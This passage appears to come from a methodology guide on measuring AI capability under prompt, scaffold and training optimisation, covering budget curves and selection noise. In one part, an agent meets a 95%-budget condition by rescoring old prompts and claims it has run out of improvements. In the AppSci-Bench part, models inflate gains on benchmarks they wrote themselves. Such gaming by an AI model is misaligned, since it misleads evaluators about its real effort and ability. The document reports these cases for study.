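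Changing the scaffold's code can raise a benchmark score substantially. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended GEPA's search to any text that a program can score, including code, and applied it to an agent for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. The optimiser started with a ten-line program that called Gemini 3 Flash once and turned it into a program of more than 300 lines. The new program prompts the model for a rule, has it write code for the rule, and tests the code on the examples. It allows up to two rounds of repairs and falls back on a direct answer if they fail. Accuracy on test puzzles rose from 32.5% to 89.5%.

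No prompt could have given the original agent a way to run code, so prompt optimisation alone probably could not have achieved this score. The new agent also calls the model several times per puzzle, and some of the gain may come from that extra computation. The evaluator should report the cost per task next to such a score.

A new scaffold may not help until its prompts are optimised. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) tested the small model GPT-OSS-20B on tasks in a simulated grid world. They split the agent into two model calls, one to describe the scene and another to choose the action. On PutNext, a task that involves placing one object beside another, the standard single agent never succeeded, and the split agent did little better with unoptimised prompts. After optimisation, the split agent succeeded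 in up to 72.5% of episodes.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the weights. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

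If three of twelve attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.7, and each failure has one of −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.6. A single number per attempt carries little information, so GRPO usually needs many attempts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues gave it 24,000 per benchmark, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. These are the held-out scores for Qwen3 8B:

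| Benchmark | Baseline | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
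| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GRPO could in principle reach policies that no prompt produces, but it beat GEPA only on AIME. The model answered that test's 30 questions five times each, so GRPO's six-point lead is equivalent to less than two questions. GEPA's developers ran the comparison on one small model. It shows that GEPA can find larger improvements than GRPO on a modest budget, but not what much longer training would achieve. MIPROv2 ended below the baseline on three of the six benchmarks, although GEPA found improvements on all of them.

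Outside evaluators usually cannot train a closed model's weights, but in a game or a negotiation they can train a separate policy that uses no language model. Its score would show what an agent with the same observations can achieve, though it would not measure the language model's ability.

### Seed, feedback and data

The evaluator makes several choices before the search starts, and each can change the result. The seed prompt affects both the size of the gain and where the search ends up. In an extreme case, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025. The search added irrelevant trivia to an ordinary instruction, which cut the score from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the answer template and left out the answer. An optimiser that started from this prompt could produce a very large gain just by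 removing the trivia.

More detailed feedback can speed up the search and improve its final result. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues ran one optimiser twice on a dataset called Facility Support Analysis, once with a separate score for each aspect of the answer and once with only the total. The validation score reached 0.80 within 100 attempts with separate scores, compared with about 600 with only the total. The final test scores were 86.3 with separate scores and 82.5 with the total. The difference was larger for writing code for graphics chips. When the feedback included compiler errors and test failures, 32% of the programs ran at least 10% faster than the standard version, compared with 13% when the optimiser received only scores.

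Rich feedback can also give the agent information it would not otherwise have. GEPA prompts its rewriting model for "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task. Fernandes and colleagues gave the rules of the grid world to their optimiser but not to the agent, which could learn them only from its optimised prompt. This is legitimate if the evaluator discloses it, since a developer might write the same rules into a prompt. Facts about individual test tasks must not reach the agent this way.

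The data splits determine what the held-out score measures. For AIME, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues trained and validated on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested on those from 2025. The IFBench test used kinds of instruction absent from the training data, which makes it a harder test of whether a prompt generalises.

A simulated environment can generate new tasks from random seeds, so the evaluator splits the seeds between optimisation, selection and testing. Fernandes and colleagues drew 20 new seeds in each round of optimisation and kept another 20 for selection. They tried a new prompt on the selection seeds only if it beat the old one on that round's optimisation seeds. The final test used 20 further seeds with six runs each.

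### An equal budget for every method

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti et al., 2026) is a good example of how these choices interact. It tests whether scaffolds that call a model several times are better than a single call with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt when every method has the same optimisation budget. One scaffold was debate, in which two copies of a model answer, revise their answers after seeing each other's, and pass the revised answers to a final call that judges them.

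The researchers used GEPA to optimise both chain-of-thought and debate on programming problems from the website Codeforces, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. On 50 validation problems, the chain-of-thought score rose from 0.20 to 0.82, while the debate score stayed at 0.80. Debate appeared to be 60 percentage points better with the seed prompts, but it was one problem behind after optimisation.

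Much of the original gap probably came from what the seed prompts said about reading input and had little to do with debate. The test harness rejected some common ways of reading input. The chain-of-thought seed prompt did not tell the model to read one line at a time, but the optimised version does. Debate had the same budget, but its seed prompt already warned about the input problem. GEPA found nothing better than that seed, and ties went to the earliest prompt, so the final debate prompt must be the seed itself.

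These are validation figures, and the study reports no held-out score for the chain-of-thought seed. On 200 held-out problems, DeepSeek scored 60.0% with the task text alone, 70.0% with the optimised chain-of-thought prompt and 69.5% with debate. The optimised prompt's gain over the task text alone was 10 points, compared with a gain of 62 points on the validation set. The optimised prompt and debate nearly tied, as they did on the validation set, but debate used 3.7 times as many tokens per correct answer, with output tokens weighted for their higher price.

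Leins and colleagues also tested four other models and two other benchmarks. The table shows the average held-out accuracy of the five models, in per cent. "Best of three" generates three answers and selects one, and Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own answer.

| Method | Codeforces | Lichess (chess puzzles) | AMC (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task text only | 61.6 | 29.5 | 89.3 |
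| Chain-of-thought | 61.5 | 31.0 | 87.9 |
| Self-Refine | 66.1 | 30.7 | 89.8 |
| Best of three | 65.7 | 33.0 | 90.5 |
| Debate | 63.7 | 31.9 | 89.1 |

Self-Refine and best of three beat chain-of-thought on Codeforces and AMC by more than chance would explain, but debate did not do so on any benchmark. The AMC prompts were written by hand because GEPA could not improve on a seed prompt that already scored close to the maximum.

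The comparison also depends on whether the budget is counted in attempts or tokens, so the evaluator should report both. Each method could make up to 750 scored attempts within a token cap, and methods with several calls use more tokens per attempt. On Codeforces, the chain-of-thought search made all 750 attempts, debate made 448 and best of three only 216. A budget counted only in attempts would have given debate more chances to improve, but it would have used many more tokens.

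### Whether each model needs its own optimisation

Leins and colleagues optimised every prompt on DeepSeek alone, then used the prompts with all five models. Compared with the task text alone, the chain-of-thought prompts raised DeepSeek's held-out score by 10.0 points on Codeforces and 8.5 on Lichess. The other four models lost an average of 2.6 points on Codeforces and about a quarter of a point on Lichess. Their results ranged from a gain of 7 points for Qwen 3.6 on Lichess to a loss of 10.5 for GLM 4.7 Flash on Codeforces. The average for chain-of-thought in the table is flat because it combines DeepSeek's clear gains with the other models' average losses.

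Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, also report poor transfer. They evolved prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simplified version of GEPA, then tested them on GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using algebra proofs and GPQA science questions. In the six model-task comparisons, the evolved prompt did better than the better of two hand-written prompts once, tied with it twice and did worse three times.

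This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each loss probably amounts to a single problem. All the scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests 36 problems per benchmark. The evolved prompts' lead on DeepSeek itself was also one problem per benchmark. Compared with the seed prompt instead of the hand-written ones, the evolved prompts scored higher in four of the six comparisons and tied in the other two. They seem to have carried over some benefit, but not enough to beat a good hand-written prompt reliably.

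Other studies found better transfer. Prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points gained by optimising on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. A skill that Agrawal, Lee and colleagues optimised for working on one software library also transferred well, raising Claude Haiku 4.5 from 79.3% to 98.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 94.8% to 100%. Facts about a codebase are useful to any model that lacks them, but advice on how to reason may suit only the model it was optimised on.

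The evaluator should therefore optimise each model separately, with the same seed, data and budget, to compare them fairly. A shared prompt tuned on one model gives that model an advantage of unknown size. Separate runs multiply the cost, but prompt searches on short tasks can be cheap. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues spent $86 on GEPA for GPT-4.1 Mini across all six benchmarks. Searches over whole agents cost more, with the ARC-AGI run alone costing about $145.

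## Plotting score against optimisation effort

An optimised score depends on the optimiser's budget. The invented model scores 60 with a plain prompt, against a full-information reference of 90. Suppose an optimiser raises its score to 64 after 100 scored attempts, 70 after 1,000 and 72 after 10,000. The gap closed is then 13%, 33% or 40%, and a paper could report any of the three as its result. A curve of score against effort shows all three, and whether the score was still rising when the search stopped.

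### Drawing the curve

The horizontal axis shows the optimisation budget. Most papers on prompt optimisation measure this budget in scored attempts, which leaves out the calls to the model that writes new prompts, so each point should also be labelled with a token count.

Budgets should grow by a roughly constant factor, for example 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 attempts, and be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Gains usually shrink as a search goes on, so equal steps of 500 attempts would miss the early rise and put most of the points where the score changes little. The three smaller runs in this example also add relatively little work, since together they use 1,400 attempts, less than half as many as the largest run.

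An evaluator can save money by running the optimiser once and recording the best prompt found within each budget. This works only if the optimiser behaves the same way whatever its total budget. SkillOpt makes smaller edits as a run goes on, so stopping it a third of the way through is different from planning a run a third as long. Such an optimiser needs a separate run for each point on the curve. Every point also needs several runs with different random seeds, since one lucky run can change the shape of the whole curve.

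The vertical axis should show the score on held-out tasks, with the baseline score plotted at zero effort. At each budget, the evaluator takes the prompt the optimiser would return if the search ended there and scores it on the test set. This curve can fall while the validation score rises. The evaluator should choose the budget for the headline score before seeing the test scores, so that the test set stays held out.

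### The expected best of n trials

The simplest optimiser writes n prompts independently, scores them all and keeps the best. An evaluator can calculate its curve from a single batch of trials. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected score of the best trial for every n up to the number of trials run. They were writing about training neural networks, but the mathematics is the same for prompts.

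Let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all n of them do, and for independent trials the probabilities multiply:

P(best ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

The probability that the best score is exactly v is therefore F(v)ⁿ minus the same expression for the next lower score. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best. Nobody knows F, but an evaluator who has run N trials can estimate it. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, a fraction i/N of them are no higher than the i-th score vᵢ, so:

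expected best of n ≈ sum over i of vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ]

Suppose five prompts score 58, 60, 61, 64 and 70. For n = 2, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best score is 64.8. With one prompt, the expected score is 62.6.

This estimate is biased, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, and its errors tend to be on the low side. The formula treats the trials as if the evaluator could draw the same one twice, and a repeated draw adds nothing. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative. Averaging the best score over every possible set of n different trials also removes the bias:

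| n | Formula above | Average over sets of different trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| 3 | 66.2 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| 5 | 67.8 | 70.0 |

Neither column can exceed 70, the best score in the batch, however large n is. The right-hand end of such a curve depends almost entirely on one or two lucky trials, so an evaluator should run many more trials than the largest n on the plot.

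The curve of independent trials is a useful standard for cleverer optimisers. In the earlier invented case, ordinary prompts had a median score of 60 and a 95th percentile of 67. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best is 66.5 for 10 prompts, 70.7 for 100 and 73.8 for 1,000. About 65 prompts are enough to expect a 70. An optimiser that scored 65 candidates to reach 70 would have done no better than writing prompts at random. (This assumes exact scores. On a small validation set, selection noise would account for part of the rise.)

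The calculation doesn't work for GEPA or MIPROv2, because their later trials depend on earlier ones. For these optimisers, the evaluator has to repeat the search.

The idea of reporting a tuning budget came from research on hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training a neural network. Dodge and colleagues used their curves to estimate the budgets behind published results. In one case the baselines had received too little tuning, and in another the researchers had used about 18 days of processor time without reporting it.

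Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, applied the same reasoning to the algorithms that train networks, such as Adam and stochastic gradient descent. They trained networks with many random settings and stored the results. For each budget, they drew that number of results at random, noted the best, and averaged it over many repeats. An algorithm with one excellent but hard-to-find setting can lose at a small budget to an algorithm that works tolerably with most settings, but beat it at a large one. Across nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most reliable choice, even at large budgets.

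### Budget curves for prompt optimisers

GEPA's score on HotpotQA appears to flatten as the number of attempts grows. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA with the small model Qwen3-8B and reported scores of 0.40 after 600 attempts, 0.53 after 2,400 and 0.57 after 16,700. The fourfold increase in attempts gained 13 points, and the sevenfold increase that followed gained 4.

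The three points on the curve are less reliable than they look. After 600 attempts GEPA was still returning the seed prompt, so the first point is the baseline. Spangher and colleagues ran GEPA three times at 16,700 attempts, with different random seeds, and the runs scored 0.567, 0.413 and 0.402. The curve shows the best of these, 0.57. Their average is 0.46, lower than the score reported for 2,400 attempts, and two of the three runs barely improved on the seed prompt. On LiveBench, another benchmark, GEPA's prompt scored 0.710 after 600 attempts and 0.695 after 18,708, a difference small enough to be chance.

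A different optimiser did better on HotpotQA with the same 16,700 attempts. Spangher and colleagues' own method, ε-estimation, scored 0.643, nearly eight points above GEPA's best run. It builds a prompt from short pieces of advice, such as an instruction to leave out filler words:

1. Collect candidate pieces from a language model's suggestions and from prompts that GEPA has written.
2. Measure how much each piece raises the score when added alone to the starting prompt.
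3. Add the helpful pieces one at a time, the best first, and keep the version of the prompt that scores highest.
4. Try deleting each piece and restoring pieces left out earlier.
5. Check on separate tasks that the result beats the starting prompt, and return the starting prompt if it does not.

Spangher and colleagues also tried to estimate how much a longer search would add. They first estimate how many useful pieces exist, using a method that ecologists developed for counting species. If most pieces turn up repeatedly in independent searches, few remain undiscovered. If most turn up only once, many do. With S pieces found, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimate is:

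total pieces ≈ S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

For 50 pieces, of which 20 appeared once and 9 twice, this gives 50 + 380/20 = 69, so about 19 are missing.

Fitting a curve to the score as pieces are added to the prompt gives an estimate of how much the missing pieces would add. One possible form is a − b × k⁻ᶜ, where k is the number of pieces in the prompt and a is the asymptote, which the curve approaches but never reaches. With a = 0.70, b = 0.30 and c = 0.5, the predicted score is 0.64 for 25 pieces and 0.67 for 100.

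The fitted curves predict well over short distances. When Spangher and colleagues fitted only the early part of each curve and predicted the rest, the median error was about 0.02 for up to eight further pieces. The fitted asymptotes were much less reliable as ceilings. Later scores exceeded them 27% of the time, whereas a ceiling with 95% confidence should be exceeded only 5% of the time. On the claim-checking benchmark HoVer, later scores exceeded the asymptote 56% of the time.

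Fitting at least eight points and requiring the asymptote to be no lower than the best score already seen reduced the failure rate to 2.4% for predictions up to eight pieces ahead. But on five of the six benchmarks, the corrected asymptote equalled that best score, so it gave no estimate of any further improvement.

The estimate also depends on the model that suggests the pieces. For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 pieces when Qwen3-8B made the suggestions and 1,061 when a stronger model did. Spangher and colleagues therefore present each ceiling as a limit on their own search process. A ceiling over all possible prompts would not be useful, because a prompt that lists the correct answers could score 100% on many benchmarks.

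### When the plateau comes from the optimiser

BudgetAPO, an optimiser designed for small budgets, provides a clearer case of two optimisers with different curves on the same model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, built it to avoid spending most of the budget on validation. It first scores the seed prompt on 16 tasks and measures the standard deviation σ of the scores. It then picks the number of tasks on which to compare prompts:

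tasks per comparison = (σ / 0.10)²

The result is rounded and kept between 10 and 30. If σ is 0.48, each comparison uses 23 tasks. BudgetAPO writes two new prompts per round, so each round uses 46 attempts. A budget of 250 attempts is enough for the 16 probe attempts, 23 attempts to score the seed prompt, and four rounds. On a task with little noise, each comparison uses only 10 tasks, so the same budget is enough for 11 rounds.

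Liu and colleagues tested BudgetAPO, GEPA and four other optimisers on seven benchmarks. With Gemma-4-31B, the seed prompt averaged 65.6%. BudgetAPO reached 71.6% after 250 attempts and then stayed between 71.2% and 71.6% up to 1,000. GEPA scored 67.1% after 250 attempts and needed 1,000 to reach 71.9%. An evaluator who tried budgets only up to 250 would have measured a gain of 1.5 points with GEPA and 6 points with BudgetAPO.

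On another model, GPT-OSS-20B, GEPA scored between 59.2% and 60.1% with budgets of 100 to 300 attempts, then 64.3% with 350. BudgetAPO had already scored 64.9% with 100. GEPA's curve was flat up to 300 attempts because its first step, scoring the seed prompt on the validation set, took 300 attempts on most of these benchmarks, so with a smaller budget it had no chance to improve the prompt. A smaller validation set would probably have let the score rise at a lower budget, though with noisier choices between prompts.

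The evaluator could have exposed this plateau without further model calls by comparing the text of the returned prompt with the seed. Over five models and seven benchmarks with 250 attempts each, GEPA returned the seed unchanged in 86% of runs and BudgetAPO in 13%. A flat curve made of unchanged prompts doesn't show how well a better prompt could score.

The size of BudgetAPO's lead is less certain than the cause of GEPA's plateau. Liu and colleagues developed BudgetAPO, and the target of 0.10 in its formula is the value that gave the best score on Gemma-4-31B's test tasks. Other values gave 69.2% to 70.3%, still above GEPA's 67.1%. They also counted only attempts at tasks, not calls to the model that rewrites the prompts.

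On Gemma-4-31B, the two optimisers ended within a point of each other at 1,000 attempts. That agreement is better evidence of a real limit than either curve alone, but it is still weak. Both optimisers started from the same five-word seed and used the same model to rewrite prompts from failures, so they could easily have missed the same improvements. How much robustness a flat curve can establish depends on how many different searches have failed.

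### Compute spent running the policy

The budgets so far pay for finding a policy. A developer spends that effort once, but pays for the tokens that the finished policy uses every time it attempts a task:

total cost = cost of the search + number of tasks × cost per task

If a search costs $50 and the new prompt adds one cent to every task, the extra running cost exceeds the search cost after 5,000 tasks. Spending more on the search or on each task can raise a score, so an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of one should hold the other fixed.

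In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of inference compute while keeping the scaffold fixed. They tested six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks, running each task ten times with token limits at or above those in published tests. The model could submit many answers in each run, and in half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

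Their curves show the average score that runs had reached after using a given number of tokens. A run keeps credit for its best answer even if the model later replaces it with a worse one, so the curves never fall. The table gives the average gain in score between the usual published token limit and the limit in this experiment. The last column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

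| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit tested | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
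| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in the token limit, scores improved faster on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam. TerminalBench gained 1.3 points from a 37% increase, while Humanity's Last Exam gained 11.9 points from a 78-fold increase. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems.

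McFadyen and colleagues measure whether a curve has flattened by its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the slope is below one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The rule is too fine for most prompt-optimisation curves. On a held-out set of 300 tasks, 0.3 points is less than one task. McFadyen and colleagues can detect smaller changes because they read the whole curve from the same runs, cut off at different lengths.

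On HealthBench, all six models reached their plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. But hardly any run came near the limit of 10 million, because the scaffold ended a run once the model had given three equivalent answers in a row. At least 99.5% of runs ended this way. The flat line therefore shows how the models scored when they stopped early, and is much weaker evidence of how they would have scored if they had used 10 million tokens.

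Other ways of using compute did raise HealthBench results. McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38. Counting the best of a run's submissions instead of the first raised the success rate by 14.2 points. Splitting the token budget across ten separate attempts and counting the best raised the success rate from 50.1% to 78.4%. Both gains require a way to recognise the best answer, which a patient asking a medical question would not have. McFadyen and colleagues attribute the plateau to their test protocol and leave open whether the cause is missing medical knowledge, the judge or the scaffold.

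Token limits also affect comparisons between generations of models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

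### Unspent budgets and effort that does not help

An optimiser can use much less effort than the evaluator's budget allows, especially when it is an agent that decides when to stop. In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would like. It could learn the judge's taste only by requesting scores, which used up a fixed budget. As the budget grew, the agent used a smaller and smaller share of it.

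The researchers tried several ways to make the agent continue. When they told it to work harder after every submission, it declared in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of improvements, with more than half the budget left on average. When they made the final test conditional on using 95% of the budget, the agent used up the remainder by rescoring prompts it already had. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy after each submission worked much better. Each new copy received a summary, the saved prompt and the earlier results, but not the long conversation. These resets, combined with some general advice, roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

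Part of the advice given to GPT-5.5 was a short note saying that the task was learnable and that a near-perfect prompt existed. With a budget of 1,000 scores, the note alone raised GPT-5.5's result from 0.133 to 0.412. GPT-5.5 had no new data or tools, so the first score greatly understated what it could do as an optimiser. But the researchers knew that the task was learnable, and a developer with a new problem might not. The curve should show the effort used, with the allowed budget stated beside it. Otherwise, a search that stopped early will look like one that ran out of improvements.

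Extra effort can also leave a score unchanged or lower it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21. The abstract's claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong, because the 21 include ties. If reasoning effort made no difference, about half the combinations would come out lower by chance, so the count mainly shows that the benefit was inconsistent.

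Kapoor and colleagues' comparison is also narrow, with only two levels of effort per combination. For the Claude models, the higher level was 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens per call. The models compared, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer models may use extra reasoning better.

Prompt searches can also lower scores. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 13% of the new prompts that BudgetAPO returned scored more than a point below the seed prompt on held-out tasks, as did 27% of those that MIPROv2 returned.

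### Training budgets

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the horizontal axis is the number of training steps. In *Agentick*, for example, Berseth (2026) trained 148 policies, one for each combination of 37 kinds of task in simulated grid worlds and four levels of difficulty. The policies learned from images of the grid through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common method that makes successful actions more likely through small updates to the policy.

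Agentick reports an oracle-normalised score, which is the fraction of the gap between random play and an oracle that an agent closes. The oracle is a program written to solve each task. Quadrupling training from 500,000 to 2 million steps raised the normalised score from 0.226 to 0.287, closing another 6% of the gap, and raised the success rate from 13.5% to 19.6%.

Periodic checks during training, available for 126 of the policies, give more points on the curve. The success rates are higher than in the final test, so only their shape is comparable:

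| Training steps | Success rate | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 24.3% | |
| 1 million | 32.9% | 8.6 points |
| 1.5 million | 37.7% | 4.8 points |
| 2 million | 39.3% | 1.6 points |

On a linear axis, the curve looks almost flat by the end. On a logarithmic axis it is still rising, since doubling training from 500,000 to 1 million steps added 8.6 points and doubling it again to 2 million added 6.4. The gain in the last row may be small because PPO was approaching its limit, or because that row covers only a third more training. A run of 4 million steps would distinguish the two explanations.

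Even if PPO's score has plateaued, other policies score much higher on these tasks. Berseth also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 250,000 examples of the oracle's moves, and it achieved a normalised score of 0.447.

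## Checking whether a gain is real and what produced it

The gain an optimiser reports is usually too large, because it includes selection noise. Even a gain that persists on new tasks may not be the improvement the evaluator wanted, because a prompt can raise a score just by getting the model to write its answers in the form the grader accepts.

### How much gain luck can produce

Suppose an optimiser writes k prompts that are exactly as good as the seed prompt, and scores them all on the same n validation tasks. Each prompt's true gain is zero, so any measured gain is due to chance. Let σ be the standard deviation, across tasks, of the new prompt's score minus the seed's. A prompt's measured gain is the average of n such differences, so its standard error is σ/√n.

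The optimiser keeps the luckiest of the k prompts. The chance that a normally distributed error exceeds z standard errors is roughly e^(−z²/2), so about k × e^(−z²/2) of the prompts will exceed that level. Setting this number to 1 gives the level that about one prompt should reach, z = √(2 ln k). Hence:

selection noise ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

Using four times as many validation tasks halves the noise. Trying 100 prompts instead of 10 raises it by 41%.

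Giummarra and colleagues applied this formula to their own runs. On HotpotQA, GEPA scored nine prompts on 100 validation tasks, and σ was 0.181. The formula gives (0.181/√100) × √(2 ln 9) = 0.038, or 3.8 points. GEPA's validation gain was 1.3 points, well within what luck could produce. On 500 held-out questions, the chosen prompt scored 0.8 points below the seed prompt.

The formula assumes that the errors are normal and independent, that σ is the same for every candidate, and that no candidate is truly better than the seed. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it also gives too high an estimate when k is small. For four candidates, √(2 ln k) is 1.67, but the expected maximum of four standard normal errors is 1.03. For nine candidates, the expected maximum is 1.49, which lowers the estimate for GEPA's run from 3.8 points to 2.7, still twice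 the observed gain.

The assumption of independence also fails, because an optimiser's prompts are often rewrites of one another and succeed or fail on the same tasks. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only about half of the noise variance was specific to each candidate. The rest moved all the candidates' scores up or down together, so it did not affect which one the optimiser selected.

A simulation avoids the normal approximation:

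1. Take the winning prompt's difference from the seed on each validation task, and subtract the average so that the differences sum to zero.
2. Flip the sign of each difference at random and average the results. This imitates a prompt with no real effect.
3. Do this k times and keep the best average.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 20,000 times to see how large a gain luck produces.

The table compares both methods with the results of the four DeepSeek V4 Flash runs. MATH-500 is the set of competition mathematics problems. All gains are in points, and the GEPA gains are based on a composite score that also rewards correct formatting and completed calls.

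| Run | n | k | σ | Formula | Simulated median | Simulated 95th percentile | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 0.181 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 0.231 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.323 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 0.240 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

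One GEPA run and one SkillOpt run both gained 6.0 points on validation. The GEPA run used three candidates and 100 tasks, and most of its gain carried over to new problems. Almost none of the gain carried over from the SkillOpt run, which used 20 candidates and 50 tasks. The simulation treats the candidates as independent, so Giummarra and colleagues use it as a diagnostic rather than a rule for accepting prompts.

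The largest reversal in the study was SkillOpt's result with Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, where a large gain on the selection tasks became a loss on the test. The edited skill scored about the same on both sets (0.776 and 0.789), but the seed scored 0.620 on the 100 selection tasks and 0.822 on the 500 test tasks. Both sets came from one shuffled collection, and a 20-point gap is more than five standard errors. Something other than selection noise probably lowered the seed's selection score, such as failed calls or the way SkillOpt presents the seed to the model.

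### Validation gains against held-out gains

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement directly by scoring prompts on 600 questions that the optimisers never used. They ran GEPA with Qwen3.5-4B on three tasks, using 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 scored attempts. These are the average gains over five runs, in points:

| Task | Gain on validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
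|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by the kind of answer they need) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set barely improved GEPA's prompts. After 2,250 attempts, the held-out gain on TREC was 19.0 points with 256 validation questions and 18.5 with 16. The small set had left enough budget for GEPA to build a pool of 91 prompts, compared with 9 for the large one. MIPROv2 benefited more from the larger set, gaining 11.4 held-out points on TREC with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16. A small validation set therefore makes the reported gain less trustworthy, but does not always lead to a worse prompt.

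Other optimisers show the same pattern. In a run on sentiment classification, *SPLICE* (2026) reports that the chosen prompt's gain over the seed prompt fell from 5.9 points on validation (59.9 against 54.0) to 0.1 on the test (56.3 against 56.2).

The overstatement can be worse when the model building an agent also writes the tests. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had language models build agents for seven business tasks, such as checking invoices and handling airline bookings. The models could write an internal benchmark and improve their agents against it. In the runs they analysed with Claude Opus 4.8, the average gain was 16.9 points on the internal benchmarks and 3.2 points on the held-out evaluation. Across all models, the internal benchmarks had a median of 7.5 examples, and 65% of the agents reached a near-perfect score on them.

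Hu and Tang recommend checking the reported gain by scoring both the seed and the final prompt on a small held-out set. With 64 questions, this takes 128 attempts. In their experiments, this check removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

### Paired tests

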